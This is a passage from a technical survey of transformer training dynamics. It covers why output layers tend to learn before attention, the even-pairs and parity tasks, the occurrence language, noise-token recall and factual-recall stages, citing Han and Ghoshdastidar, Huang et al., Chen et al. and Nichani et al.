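The same theorem gives the size of the learned part of the key–query products. For the four pairs that matter, substituting the required initialization into the formula gives about 1/(L² m^(3/2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The random products at the start are of order 1/(L√m). For L = 10 and m = 10,000, the learned part is about 10⁻⁸ and the random part about 10⁻³. Both are small, so attention is still almost uniform when the loss is close to zero, and nearly all of the drop in loss comes from changes in the MLP and the value vectors.

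This fits the structure of the proof, which first shows that the loss can fall under uniform attention and then bounds the damage from deviations. It also means that, although attention moves in a sensible direction during joint training, the task does not test whether joint training can find an attention pattern that the solution requires.

The experiment ran gradient descent for 30,000 epochs on 60 sequences of five words, with 256 neurons and m = 128. The key–query products stayed flat in Phase 1 and then moved visibly in the predicted directions. But this setup does not meet the theorem's conditions. It uses Kaiming initialization (a standard scaling of random weights), m is smaller than the number of neurons, and the irrelevant words have to repeat because there are only 64 embedding dimensions.

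The theorem requires that no irrelevant word repeats anywhere in the training set. Together with the condition on n, this requires a vocabulary of at least order L³, or about a million words for sequences of length 100. The theorem also assumes that the embeddings are orthonormal and fixed, that the four types of sequence occur in exact proportions, and that training follows gradient flow. The model has one head and one layer, without positional encoding or a residual connection. The MLP is linear, and its top weights stay fixed. Yang and colleagues leave several heads, several layers, momentum, adaptive learning rates and correlated words to future work.

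### A task that uniform attention cannot solve

The "even pairs" task is to decide whether *ab* and *ba* occur an even number of times in total in a sequence of the letters a and b, which is true exactly when the first and last letters are equal. Under uniform attention, no linear output layer can solve it. For sequences of length two, *aa* and *bb* need positive scores and *ab* and *ba* need negative ones. But the scores for *aa* and *bb* have the same sum as those for *ab* and *ba*, since both pairs contain each letter once in each position.

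*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) analyses joint training on this task. Its model has fewer trained parts than Yang and colleagues' model. One matrix W replaces the product of the query and key matrices, and one vector u replaces the product of the value matrix and the linear output layer. Both start at zero. Each combination of letter and position has its own embedding, and these embeddings are orthonormal. The only query comes from the last letter, and the softmax divides the logits by a constant λ. The training set contains every sequence up to length L_max.

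By symmetry, the two letters always have equal scores at the same position. The output layer therefore learns only where a letter stands, and attention has to supply whether the first and last letters match. Suppose the first position has score 1, the second −1 and the others zero. If a matching sequence gives the first two positions attention weights of 0.40 and 0.30, the prediction is 0.10, while a non-matching sequence with weights of 0.28 and 0.37 gives −0.09.

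In the proof, the output layer moves one step before attention does, although the abstract describes the first phase by the rapid growth of attention. In the first update, positive and negative examples cancel for all sequences longer than one letter. One-letter sequences always have a positive label, since their first letter is also their last, and they raise the score of the first position to η/4, where η is the learning rate. The attention gradient is exactly zero in this update because u is still zero.

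The second update changes both layers. Attention to the first position rises in matching sequences and falls in non-matching ones. All predictions have become slightly positive, so the non-matching sequences now have larger errors, which push the scores of the later positions below zero. Attention to the second position starts to differ from attention to later ones only in the third update. Han and Ghoshdastidar also find that the output layer changes first in their language task.

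### Two phases and their rates

During Phase 1, the score of the first position grows in proportion to ηt, where t is the number of steps. The scores of the later positions fall in proportion to η²t², and the gaps between the first position's logit and the others, before division by λ, grow at least that fast. By the end of the phase, the first position gets more attention weight than the second in matching sequences and less in non-matching ones. The attention outputs of the two classes are then linearly separable, so some vector u gives every sequence the correct sign, even if the current u does not.

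In Phase 2, attention hardly changes, and u grows at least logarithmically in a direction close to the max-margin solution u* for the separated outputs. This division into phases is partly due to the learning schedule, since Huang and colleagues multiply the attention learning rate by λ during Phase 1 and remove the multiplier afterwards. They compare the schedule to Adam, which takes relatively large steps early in training.

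The theorem shows that the logistic loss falls at least as fast as roughly 1/√t. The length of u is at least about (3/5)‖u*‖ ln t, and every prediction is correct by a margin of at least (5/6)‖u‖/‖u*‖, so the margin is at least about ½ ln t. The loss is roughly e^(−margin), which gives 1/√t. The abstract gives a faster rate, 1/t, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also applies only up to a time T of order λ^(2/3)/(ηL_max).

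The proof also treats ‖u*‖ as a constant, but it depends on how much attention differs between the two classes. Let ε be the difference in the first position's weight between matching and non-matching sequences of length two. Adding the margin conditions for *aa*, *bb*, *ab* and *ba* gives ‖u*‖ ≥ 2/ε. The proof's bounds keep ε at or below order 1/(λL_max), so ‖u*‖ is at least of order λL_max. With its constants included, the lower bound on the length of u is positive only after about ‖u*‖²/η steps, which is at least of order λ²L_max²/η. For large λ this is far later than T, so the loss guarantee covers no steps.

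The experiments are stronger evidence for the two phases than the proof is. With L_max = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 2 and a first phase of 100 steps, the loss fell quickly, attention separated the classes, and u began its logarithmic growth after about 600 steps. These settings are far from the theorem's, in which λ is at least of order L_max² = 36 and the first phase lasts on the order of 1/(ηL_max) steps, or about two.

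### Parity by repeated comparison

In the "parity check" task, the model must determine whether the number of b's is even. The answer depends on every letter, and a single pass through a transformer cannot solve the task for all lengths. Huang and colleagues use chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate results and reads them again.

A model trained only on even pairs can do this without further training. At each step it compares the first and last letters, appends a if they match and b if they differ, and deletes the first letter. Starting from *babb*, the sequence becomes *abba* and then *bbaa*. The last comparison is between b and a, so the answer is b, which stands for an odd number of b's. After L − 1 comparisons, the result takes every letter into account.

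The second method, called teacher forcing, trains the model on the individual steps of the chain and supplies the correct earlier results. The sequence keeps all its letters, so the model has to compare the last letter with a position that shifts by one at each step. In the experiments, training on these steps alone failed because the gradient vanished. For a model that starts at zero, the gradient is exactly zero because the labels are balanced for every letter at every position. This balance gives u no gradient, and attention has no gradient while u is zero.

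Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the even-pairs loss on shorter sequences. The sequences of length one again give the first position a positive score, and the rest of Phase 1 follows. For the longer sequences, attention learns to treat one position, the one that the current step must compare, differently from all the others. Chain of thought turns parity into a series of comparisons, but joint training can learn them only after the easier examples have broken the initial symmetry.

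### Separate matrices with small random weights

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, study a model closer to an ordinary block. It has separate query, key and value matrices and a two-layer tanh MLP, and gradient flow trains both MLP layers. All weights start as small random numbers of size ε.

The largest term in the loss that depends on the weights is a product of three factors, the value matrix and the two MLP matrices, so it is of order ε³. The query and key matrices first enter at order ε⁵, because each attention logit contains the product of these two small matrices. Their gradients are therefore about ε² times the size of the other matrices' gradients, or one ten-thousandth for ε = 0.01. At this stage attention is uniform and tanh is almost linear, so the early equations describe a three-layer linear network.

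Chen and Luo prove that in these early equations the weights almost surely become infinite in finite time. In the actual model, the weights leave the region where the approximation holds. The value matrix also condenses onto a single direction if certain sign and alignment conditions hold, which Chen and Luo check in experiments but do not derive from the initialization. They then assume that the value and MLP weights have nearly stopped changing, and prove that the query and key matrices approach low rank after rescaling to unit size. These results describe the directions of the weights and do not guarantee a low final loss.

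Chen and colleagues follow later stages of training in the four-matrix model of *Focus and Dilution*, which has no value matrix or nonlinear MLP. The weights again start small and random. The data come from a Markov chain with one frequent token and many rarer ones, where the next token depends only on the current one. The embeddings and output projection first condense to rank one, then approach a point where the model predicts each token's overall frequency regardless of context. At that point the output layer has no gradient, but the query and key matrices grow exponentially along a single direction, and attention moves towards the frequent token.

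From this point the weights follow another closed system. The embeddings and the output projection each reduce to one number per token, and the strength of attention is a single number. If all rare tokens are equally frequent, only five numbers remain. In their equations, the growing attention moves the embeddings of the frequent token and the rare tokens in opposite directions, which gradually weakens the focus on the frequent token. Small differences between the rare tokens then add a new direction to the embeddings, and the cycle can start again. Chen and colleagues observed such cycles on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The theory explains each stage once the weights have reached its starting point, but the evidence that the first stage leads to the second is experimental.

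Other recent proofs reduce the number of unknowns before analyzing training. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) trains the value matrix together with a merged key–query matrix, and shows that both keep fixed patterns in which only the coefficients change. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses long contexts of independent tokens, for which the softmax average approaches a linear function of the query. The training loss then approaches that of matrix factorization, a well-understood problem in which the product of the trained matrices is fitted to a target.

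## Why the output layer tends to learn before attention

In both the word-detection task and the even-pairs task, the output layer changes before attention does. This order could result from the chosen initialization, or it could be necessary for learning. Han and Ghoshdastidar test this by training the two layers in different orders on a task simple enough for proofs. Training the output layer briefly and then training attention succeeds, but the reverse order can fail.

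### Finding one symbol in a word of any length

In formal language theory, a word is a finite sequence of symbols from an alphabet, and a language is a set of words. The occurrence language of a symbol s is the set of words that contain s. An alphabet of d symbols has d such languages, and the model has to learn from labelled words which symbol is the target.

Han and Ghoshdastidar generate a word by drawing symbols uniformly and stopping after each one with probability 1/(d − 1). Words have an average length of d − 1 and no maximum length. Exactly half of them contain the target, and the label y is +1 for these words and −1 for the rest.

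The model is the two-vector model from the first section, with attention logits a_i and output weights b_i:

f = Σ_i g_i b_i − 1

Here g_i is the total attention on all copies of symbol i. The ideal solution has b_s = 2, all other output weights at zero, and all attention on s whenever it occurs. The squared loss is at most ε if the target's logit exceeds the others by ln(4d/ε²), which is about 14.5 for d = 50 and ε = 0.01.

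Attention matters here because the words vary in length. Under uniform attention, the target symbol s gets all the attention in the one-symbol word s, so b_s should be 2. In a 100-symbol word with a single s, it gets 0.01 of the attention, so b_s would have to be 200 if the other output weights are zero. When attention concentrates on s, one value of b_s can work for both words.

### What each layer can do alone

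Suppose that the output weights stay fixed at values chosen without knowledge of the target, and that the target is the symbol with the smallest weight. If this weight is at least 1, no prediction is negative, so the model gets every word without the target wrong. If it is below 1, a correct prediction for a word without the target is negative, and it stays negative after some copies of the target are inserted, when it should no longer be. Han and Ghoshdastidar use this argument, which holds for any logits, to prove that the loss stays above 1/32 for at least one target, however attention is trained.

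Training only the output layer also fails for at least one target. The proof takes the symbol with the lowest fixed logit and uses the conflict between short and long words. The lower bound on the loss is 1/864, much smaller than the loss of ½ from always predicting zero.

This second failure depends on the squared loss. If attention is uniform, with b_s = B² and every other output weight equal to −B, words without the target get the prediction −B − 1. Words with the target get at least B − 1 if they have no more than B/2 symbols. Longer words become exponentially rare as B grows, so a logistic loss goes to zero. That loss is convex in b, so gradient descent on the output layer alone could bring it as close to zero as desired. With squared loss, large weights increase the loss by pushing predictions for short words far above 1.

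Fixed attention can also be sufficient if there are enough heads. With d heads, each can attend to a different symbol, and the output layer only has to select the right head. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that c√d heads are too few, for a small constant c, if the combined length of the output weights is at most d^(1/4). Their proof needs this bound, and they do not know whether the result holds without it. Because c is so small in the proof, the result applies to two heads only when the alphabet has about 19,000 symbols or more.

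### Why one attention step is not enough at the start

In feed-forward networks, one gradient step on the lower layer can be enough to learn useful features, after which only the output layer needs training. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that the same schedule fails for the occurrence language. They start with uniform attention and arbitrary output weights, take one attention step of any size, and then use the best possible output weights. For d ≥ 9, the loss still stays above 1/6,912 for at least one target.

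The proof compares all d possible targets. If symbol i is the target, every word that contains it has label +1. The gradient step therefore changes the target's own logit in proportion to the average of

(1 − f) g_i (b_i − b̄)

where b̄ = Σ_j g_j b_j is the attention-weighted average of the output weights. For any word, the terms g_i (b_i − b̄) add up to zero over all symbols. The changes for the d possible targets therefore also add up to zero, so for at least one of them the logit does not rise. The step also leaves the sum of all logits at zero. This target thus ends up with a logit no higher than average, and the output layer again faces the conflict between short and long words.

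With small random output weights, predictions start near −1, so words that contain the target have the largest errors. The attention step raises these predictions by favouring symbols that happen to have large output weights, whether or not they include the target. In the experiments with 50 symbols, training attention first gave an average accuracy of 0.76, while training only the output layer and leaving attention at its random initial values gave 0.86.

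The lower bound holds for the worst-case target under squared loss. Under logistic loss, the same calculation as before shows that the output layer could still solve the task after a bad attention step.

### One output step, then one attention step

The schedule that works starts with all logits and output weights at zero and has three phases. For d ≥ 3, any target and any ε between 0 and 1, the final loss is at most ε under these conditions:

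| Phase | Layer | Step size | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output | 0 < η₁ < (d − 1)/2 | 1 |
| 2 | Attention | η₂ > (20(d − 1)²/η₁) ln(8d/ε) | 1 |
| 3 | Output | 1 | At least 4d ln(16d/ε) |

In Phase 1 every prediction is −1, so only words that contain the target produce an error. Averaged over all words, each symbol gets 1/d of the attention. The target occurs only in the positive half of the words, so its average share in those words is 2/d, roughly twice that of any other symbol. After one step, the target's output weight is 2η₁/d, which is η₁/(d − 1) larger than each of the other weights. For d = 50 and η₁ = 20, the target's output weight is 0.80 and the others are 0.39.

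This difference gives attention a direction. When all other symbols have the same output weight b_j, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the target's logit is

df/da_s = g_s (1 − g_s)(b_s − b_j)

In the example, b_s − b_j is 0.41, and without Phase 1 it would be zero. A smaller output step gives a smaller attention gradient, so the required η₂ is inversely proportional to η₁. The upper limit on η₁ keeps all output weights below 1, so predictions for words with the target are still too low and the attention step raises the target's logit.

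The attention step size η₂ has no upper limit, because a larger step only concentrates attention further. In the example, a final loss of 0.01 requires η₂ above about 25,400. Phase 3 then needs about 2,260 steps to bring the output weights close to their best values.

These conditions apply to training with the exact population gradient. Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove a version for finite samples, with slightly different step sizes. Phases 1 and 2 share a sample of order d ln d words, and Phase 3 uses a fresh sample of order (ln d)/ε. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether the task requires samples this large.

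### Earlier evidence for the same order

Snell and colleagues tested the order of learning on LSTM models in 2021. They trained a model with attention held uniform, then measured, for each input word, how probable the correct output became when the model attended only to that word. In a normally trained model, the word that received the most attention ranked in the top 5% by this measure in 18% to 65% of cases across eleven datasets, compared with 5% to 8% by chance.

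The reverse test froze everything except attention, on six text classification datasets. Even at the best point in training, the resulting attention agreed with normal attention in only 8% to 19% of cases. Attention therefore learned little without a trained output layer, although the output layer could learn much of what it needed while attention was still untrained.

In the same paper, an LSTM model learned to copy a sequence within 300 iterations but always failed when it had to output the same words in a fixed shuffled order. Both tasks require the same word associations, so knowing them was not enough to learn the second task. The LSTM is biased towards attending from left to right, which suits copying but not the shuffled order.

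*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied the order of learning in a two-layer transformer. In its data, certain "trigger" characters are always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that character changes from one sequence to the next. The model has to find the trigger's earlier occurrence and copy the character that followed it. The first attention layer links each character to its predecessor, and the second uses this link to find the character to copy. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

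In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. When they trained only the matrices that determine attention, the model did not learn. The second layer's output matrix, which maps attended characters to predictions, learned the correct associations even while attention was almost uniform. Predictions were still poor at that point because the almost uniform attention mixed the correct character with all the others in the sequence.

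They also proved that three gradient steps can build the mechanism, first on the output matrix, then on second-layer attention, and finally on first-layer attention. The first step works because the correct character always appears in the sequence, whereas any other character appears only by chance. The proof assumes unlimited data, nearly orthogonal embeddings, a single trigger per sequence and a simplified second layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar write that this earlier work does not explore which layer has to learn first, but the freezing experiment does address that question. Han and Ghoshdastidar add a proof that some other orders fail.

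Han and Ghoshdastidar do not cite an even closer predecessor, *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023). Oymak and colleagues analyse a similar two-vector model in which a fixed fraction of the tokens carries the label and the rest are noise. Training starts from zero and consists of one output step, one attention step and another output step, each on a separate sample. They prove that if the relevant tokens are distinctive enough, attention then concentrates on those tokens and the model classifies new inputs with a small error. The proof also requires a small first output step, because too large a step can reverse the direction in which attention learns. Their inputs have a fixed length, and they do not prove that attention-first training fails.

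### Comparing the orders on six tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared joint training with several staged schedules on six tasks, with 50 random seeds each. Besides the occurrence language, they used:

- OR, where a word must contain at least one of two unknown symbols.
- AND, where it must contain both.
- Even pairs, with all 2,046 strings of up to ten letters.
- A one-layer version of the trigger task, in which each position already has access to the preceding token.
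- Single-location regression, where the answer is a number that depends on one token whose position varies.

The table shows average test accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the test loss:

| Training | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | Trigger task | Regression loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
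| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention, output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output, attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Joint training learns all six tasks, and the three-phase schedule matches it on every task except AND. On even pairs, the schedule reaches the same accuracy but has a higher training loss, 0.08 compared with 0.01.

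For the occurrence language, the first two phases give perfect accuracy, but this depends on a larger output step than the theorem allows. The experiment used η₁ ≈ 33 in the theorem's units, and the limit for 50 symbols is 24.5. With a step within the limit, b_s stays below 1 after Phase 1, so even if the model had perfect attention, its prediction for words containing the target would be negative until Phase 3.

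AND needs more than one head, so the experiment used four. The attention phase also took 1,250 steps instead of one, because a single step did not make the heads attend to different symbols. Attention-only training reached 0.94 and the three-phase schedule reached 0.93, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (0.06 to 0.07). Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several randomly initialized heads, some output weights may already favour a target symbol, so attention gets a useful gradient without an output step first.

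Snell and colleagues had seen something similar in their sequence-copying task. An eight-head model usually succeeded if even one head's initialization would have succeeded when trained alone, and usually failed otherwise.

The number of heads may not be the only reason for the AND result. The random weights for AND had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.1 for the occurrence language, so the output weights differed much more from the start. Testing the explanation would require varying the number of heads and the initial scale separately.

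In joint training, two heads each learn to attend to one of the two target symbols. With the three-phase schedule, only one head does this reliably, and the second often gives its target little more attention than it gives the other symbols. If all four heads start at zero, they stay identical, and accuracy is only 0.68.

### What the staged analysis leaves out

When both layers are trained jointly on the occurrence language, the output layer also learns first. With 50 symbols, the output weights separate before attention does. Attention to the target exceeds attention to the next symbol by an average of 0.1 only at step 31, and by 0.9 at step 127. After that, the two layers converge together while the target's output weight overshoots.

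Han and Ghoshdastidar state that their analysis of separate phases cannot explain this behaviour of joint training. In the two-vector model, a possible reason for the overshoot is that the output layer first compensates for diffuse attention with a larger b_s, which then has to shrink as attention concentrates. If the other output weights are zero, the best value of b_s is 4 when the target gets half the attention and 2 when it gets all of it.

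### Order of learning and speed of learning

*Scan and Snap* assumes that the output layer learns much faster than attention. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this assumption "may reflect a necessary order of learning", but their results only partly support that, because learning first is not the same as learning faster.

In the three-phase schedule, the output layer only needs to be slightly informative before attention starts. After the first step in the example above, b_s is 0.80, far from its final value of about 2. The attention step that follows is more than 1,200 times as large as the output step. In the single-step experiments, the attention step was 10 to 40 times as large. Both ratios are the reverse of what the fast-output assumption requires. In joint training, the output layer still led at the start, even though both layers used the same learning rate, because the attention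 gradient depends on differences between the output weights.

The results therefore support an analysis in which the output layer learns first, but not one that treats it as fully adapted to the current attention pattern throughout training. With squared loss, a fully adapted output layer would still leave an error for attention to learn from in the occurrence task. With logistic loss, it could remove nearly all the error while attention stayed uniform, leaving attention little to learn.

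If attention starts learning too late, what it has to learn can also change. Snell and colleagues trained an LSTM classifier to detect a single keyword in sequences of 40 words, which is essentially the occurrence language with a fixed length. Under uniform attention, the keyword's position carried the strongest signal at first. After long training, the last position did, because the recurrent network had learned to carry the information forward. If attention had started learning only then, selecting the keyword would have helped little. The two-vector model cannot show this effect because its token representations never change.

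### When attention moves early

Even pairs is the clearest exception among the six tasks. In joint training, the output layer leads only briefly before attention grows just as fast and finishes first. This matches the two phases that Huang and colleagues found for the same task. No linear output layer can solve even pairs under uniform attention, so an analysis that solved for the output layer before letting attention change would miss most of what happens.

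Attention can also change from the first step if the output weights start out unequal, as they do with random initialization. Whether this early change helps depends on which tokens the initial weights favour. In the occurrence task with one head, it usually moved attention in the wrong direction. In the AND task, with four heads and larger initial weights, training only the attention weights reached 0.94.

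A pretrained model's output layer may already distinguish the relevant tokens. Attention can then learn from its first gradient step, even if the output layer is frozen. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that fine-tuning only attention or only the output layer could be fundamentally limited, but their proofs assume that the frozen layer contains no information about the target.

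## How training divides the work between stored associations and context

In the tasks of the previous section, attention and the output layer contribute to the same answer. Next-token prediction on ordinary text involves two kinds of prediction. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is fairly likely whatever came earlier, while "Mary" is likely only if the text has mentioned her. A feed-forward layer can predict "the" from the last word alone, without attention. Predicting "Mary" requires attention because the name is at another position.

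Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, study how training assigns these two kinds of prediction to the two layers. Attention's value matrix could also learn to output "the", but they argue that the feed-forward layer gets a much larger gradient for such associations and removes the error before the value matrix has learned much.

### Recall with a noise token

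The task is a noisy version of the trigger task from *Birth of a Transformer*. The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens, including the trigger q, and one noise token. For each sequence, the generator picks a correct token ȳ at random. Each q in the sequence is followed by ȳ with probability 1 − α and by the noise token with probability α. The sequence ends with q, and the model predicts what follows.

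The best prediction gives the correct token ȳ a probability of 1 − α and the noise token a probability of α. The noise token is the same in every sequence, so the model can store the association between q and the noise token in its weights. It has to get ȳ from the context, as in the original task.

For the theory, Chen and colleagues use one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer in parallel. Both read the input directly, and their outputs add up:

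scores = W_U (Σ_t g_t W_V x_t + W_F x_T)

Here x_t is the embedding of the token at position t plus a separate embedding of the token before it, x_T is the vector at the last position, and g_t is the attention weight. The previous-token embedding replaces a first attention layer that would link each token to its predecessor. The embeddings are orthonormal, and both they and the unembedding matrix W_U stay fixed. Training changes W_V, W_F and a merged query–key matrix, which all start at zero.

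### The first gradient step

At the start, the model gives every token a probability of 1/(N + 1). The error for the noise token, its true frequency minus this probability, is close to α. W_F receives the embedding of q in every training example, so the updates all point in the same direction. After a step of size η_f, the feed-forward layer gives the noise token a score of about η_f α.

The value matrix receives the same error, but its input is the average of the whole context, in which each ordinary token has a share of about 1/N. Two such averages have an inner product of about N × (1/N)² = 1/N. Learning from one sequence therefore has only a weak effect on the value matrix's output for another, and its score for the noise token is of order η_v α/N. The query–key matrix doesn't change, because W_V is still zero.

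Theorem 1 adds the sampling error. Let Δ be the noise token's score minus the largest other score, and let m be the number of training sequences of length T. For large N and T and a fixed α, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms,

Δ_ff = η_f (α ± 1/√m)

Δ_attn = η_v (α/N ± [√((1/(TN) + 1/N²)/m) + 1/m])

The feed-forward signal is reliable with a number of sequences that hardly depends on N. The theorem guarantees the attention signal only when m is of order N. With N = T = 1,000, α = 0.5 and both learning rates at 1, the formulas give:

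| Training sequences | Feed-forward signal and error | Attention signal and error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.0005 ± 0.0101 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 ± 0.01 | 0.0005 ± 0.0001 |

The theorem shows that order N sequences are enough for attention, but it doesn't show that fewer would be too few. The N-fold gap comes from the last term, 1/m, which reflects the worst case for a single sequence. A direct calculation suggests that far fewer sequences are enough when contexts are long. After one step, the attention score is a sum over training sequences. Each term is the same error that the feed-forward layer receives, multiplied by the inner product between that sequence's average and the new sequence's average. In long contexts, nearly all these inner products are close to their mean, which is of order 1/N. The attention signal is then a scaled-down version of the feed-forward signal, with about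 the same relative error.

The difference in size is therefore better supported than the difference in sample requirements, but the size difference depends on the learning rates. Chen and colleagues point out that, with enough samples, the value matrix can also learn to predict the noise if its learning rate is about N times larger. Adam's rescaling of steps could also reduce the gap, but the synthetic experiments used SGD.

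### How attention comes to avoid the noise

With equal learning rates η, the noise score ξ from the feed-forward layer keeps moving by η(α − p) per step, where p = e^ξ/(N + e^ξ) is the predicted probability of noise. It stops when p = α, at

ξ* = ln N + ln(α/(1 − α))

For N = 1,000 and α = 0.5, this is about 6.9. The value matrix receives the same errors at about 1/N of the strength, so by then its noise score is about 0.007. Once p equals α, the average error for the noise token is zero, and neither layer learns any more about it.

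The remaining error concerns ȳ. The model still gives all ordinary tokens equal probability, but sequences whose answer is token k contain k more often than other sequences do, because k follows their triggers. The value matrix therefore starts to map each token to a prediction of that same token, at a rate of order 1/N² per step. This gives attention a gradient that favours tokens that help the prediction more than average, as in the minimal model.

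Theorem 2 describes the first attention step from this point, assuming unlimited data, large N and T, and one further condition given in the appendix. The logit for a position right after a trigger exceeds that for any other position by at least order 1/N³. Among the positions right after a trigger, the logit for those with an ordinary token exceeds that for those with the noise token by at least order 1/N⁴. Attending to the noise token doesn't help because the feed-forward layer already predicts noise correctly, and the probability of noise doesn't depend on the context.

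Before the feed-forward layer has finished learning, attention to the noise token falls for a different reason. At this stage, the value matrix maps every context token weakly to the noise prediction, which is still too low. The noise token is rarer than the others by a factor of α, so its link to the noise prediction is the weakest, and attention moves away from it. Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if the noise token were more frequent than the others.

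For N = 1,000, the two guaranteed differences are of order 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² before constants and learning rates, so attention is still practically uniform after the step. A one-step analysis gives only the initial direction of learning. It does not show that these differences grow into concentrated attention, that the loss becomes small, or that the value matrix won't pick up the noise later. Fixing the unembedding matrix also matters, because a trained one could store part of the association.

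### Removing layers after training

The experiments cover the whole of training. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with a ReLU MLP after each attention layer, on character sequences with the statistics of Shakespeare's text (N = 65, α = 0.5, 256 tokens per sequence). Within about five steps, the model predicted noise with a probability close to 1. This probability later settled near 0.5 as the model learned to find the correct token.

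They then removed the second MLP from the trained model. Without it, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98, so nearly all of the noise prediction had depended on that MLP. Among tokens that followed a trigger, the second attention layer attended to the correct ones and skipped the noise. In a model first trained without noise, this layer attended to every token that followed a trigger, and further training with noise made it drop the noise tokens. Theorem 2 predicts this behaviour only as a tiny initial tendency.

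Which feed-forward layer stores the noise depends on the architecture. Removing the first feed-forward layer instead made the model predict noise with high probability. But when the second feed-forward layer was linear, removing either one improved the predictions, and removing the first helped more.

A model without feed-forward layers still learns the noise, so its value matrices must hold both kinds of information. Chen and colleagues analyse a single linear map with two inputs, trained by gradient flow from zero, for α between 0.2 and 0.4. The map separates into two rank-one parts, one that tells the inputs apart and one that predicts the noise. The noise part has the smaller singular value. Without that part, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, with an error of order 1/√t. In the two-layer transformer without MLPs, a low-rank approximation of the first layer's value matrix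 helped only a little, and too low a rank destroyed performance.

### Checkpoints of Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B, a model from 2023, shows the same order of learning. Chen and colleagues tested its checkpoints on 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the". After about 2,000 steps, it began to favor the correct name. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", it likewise predicted "the" early in training and "Spain" later.

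Replacing one MLP matrix with a very low-rank approximation, a technique called LASER, tests where the generic word is stored. At step 14,000, the replacement raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For "Spain" and "the", the ratio rose from 0.16 to 11.3.

The model may learn to predict "the" before the name simply because "the" is very common and predicting the name requires several attention heads to work together. The truncation is better evidence of where the associations are stored, but Chen and colleagues searched for the layer and rank that worked best on each task. Their result shows that some MLP matrix contributes strongly to the generic prediction, but not that MLPs in general hold such associations and attention does not. The benefit of truncation also depends on the prompt. On school mathematics problems, truncating an MLP in the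 2024 model Phi-3 raised accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but with the standard eight examples accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%.

### Learning the relation before the subject

To complete "Madrid is located in" with "Spain", a model has to combine the subject, Madrid, with the relation, "is located in", and recall a stored fact, because "Spain" doesn't appear in the prompt. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse how gradient flow learns such facts. Each of their sequences contains one of S subjects and one of R relations, hidden among noise tokens, and ends with a marker. The subject and relation together determine the answer. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers, and these sets don't overlap.

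The model for the dynamics is one linear-attention head with orthonormal embeddings and no feed-forward layer. Two merged matrices, query–key and output–value, train together. They affect the prediction through two kinds of number: k(z), the attention score from the final marker to token z, and o_a(z), what token z contributes to answer a. The total score of answer a is

Σ_t k(z_t) o_a(z_t)

Adding each word's contribution to the scores is enough to find the right answer. "Capital" raises the scores of all capitals and "France" raises the scores of all answers about France, so Paris, the only answer in both groups, scores highest.

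Because each contribution is a product of two trained numbers, k(z)² − Σ_a o_a(z)² stays constant during training for every token z. Nichani and colleagues choose small positive starting values that make this difference positive, so no attention score can cross zero. They prove that the loss converges to zero from these starting values.

Nichani and colleagues also prove that the model passes through an intermediate stage if there are many more subjects than relations. The theorem requires S ≥ 8R√(2D), a large number of noise tokens and equally frequent subject–relation pairs. If the initialization is small enough, the prediction at some point comes close to the distribution of answers given the relation alone, while the weights for subjects and noise tokens are still near zero. Given a prompt for the capital of France, the model would output a random capital. They call this stage "hallucination".

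The relation comes first because each relation appears in 1/R of the sequences and each subject in only 1/S. As with the logit a = qk, the product form then amplifies the difference, because growth from small values is exponential. If all answers are equally frequent, linearizing the equations gives these rates:

relation: √(1 − 1/R) / (R√D)

subject: √(1 − 1/D) / (S√R)

For S = 16, R = 4 and D = 8, the rates are 0.077 and 0.029. By the time a relation's attention score has grown a thousandfold, a subject's has grown about ninefold.

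Nichani and colleagues used these sizes in their experiment, although the theorem would require at least 128 subjects. The loss started at ln 32 ≈ 3.5, the value for a uniform guess among all 32 answers. It levelled off at ln 8 ≈ 2.1, the value for a uniform guess among the right relation's eight answers, and then fell to zero. A softmax head with random embeddings showed a similar intermediate stage, so the effect does not depend on linear attention.

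Training eventually moves past this stage, so the theorem describes facts that a model is still learning and doesn't explain wrong answers about facts that appeared often enough in training. It also doesn't determine which layer would store the facts if an MLP were trained alongside attention. A construction by Nichani and colleagues shows that either layer could store them, given enough parameters, but not which one would do so under gradient descent.

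### Early weights from the statistics of natural text

The theories so far use artificial sequences. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of early training steps to natural text. Its model has several attention layers with residual connections, a causal mask and trained weights for relative position, but no feed-forward layers or normalization. Each token has its own coordinate, so the weight matrices are tables of token pairs. All the matrices train together by gradient descent on the full dataset, starting from zero or very small random values.

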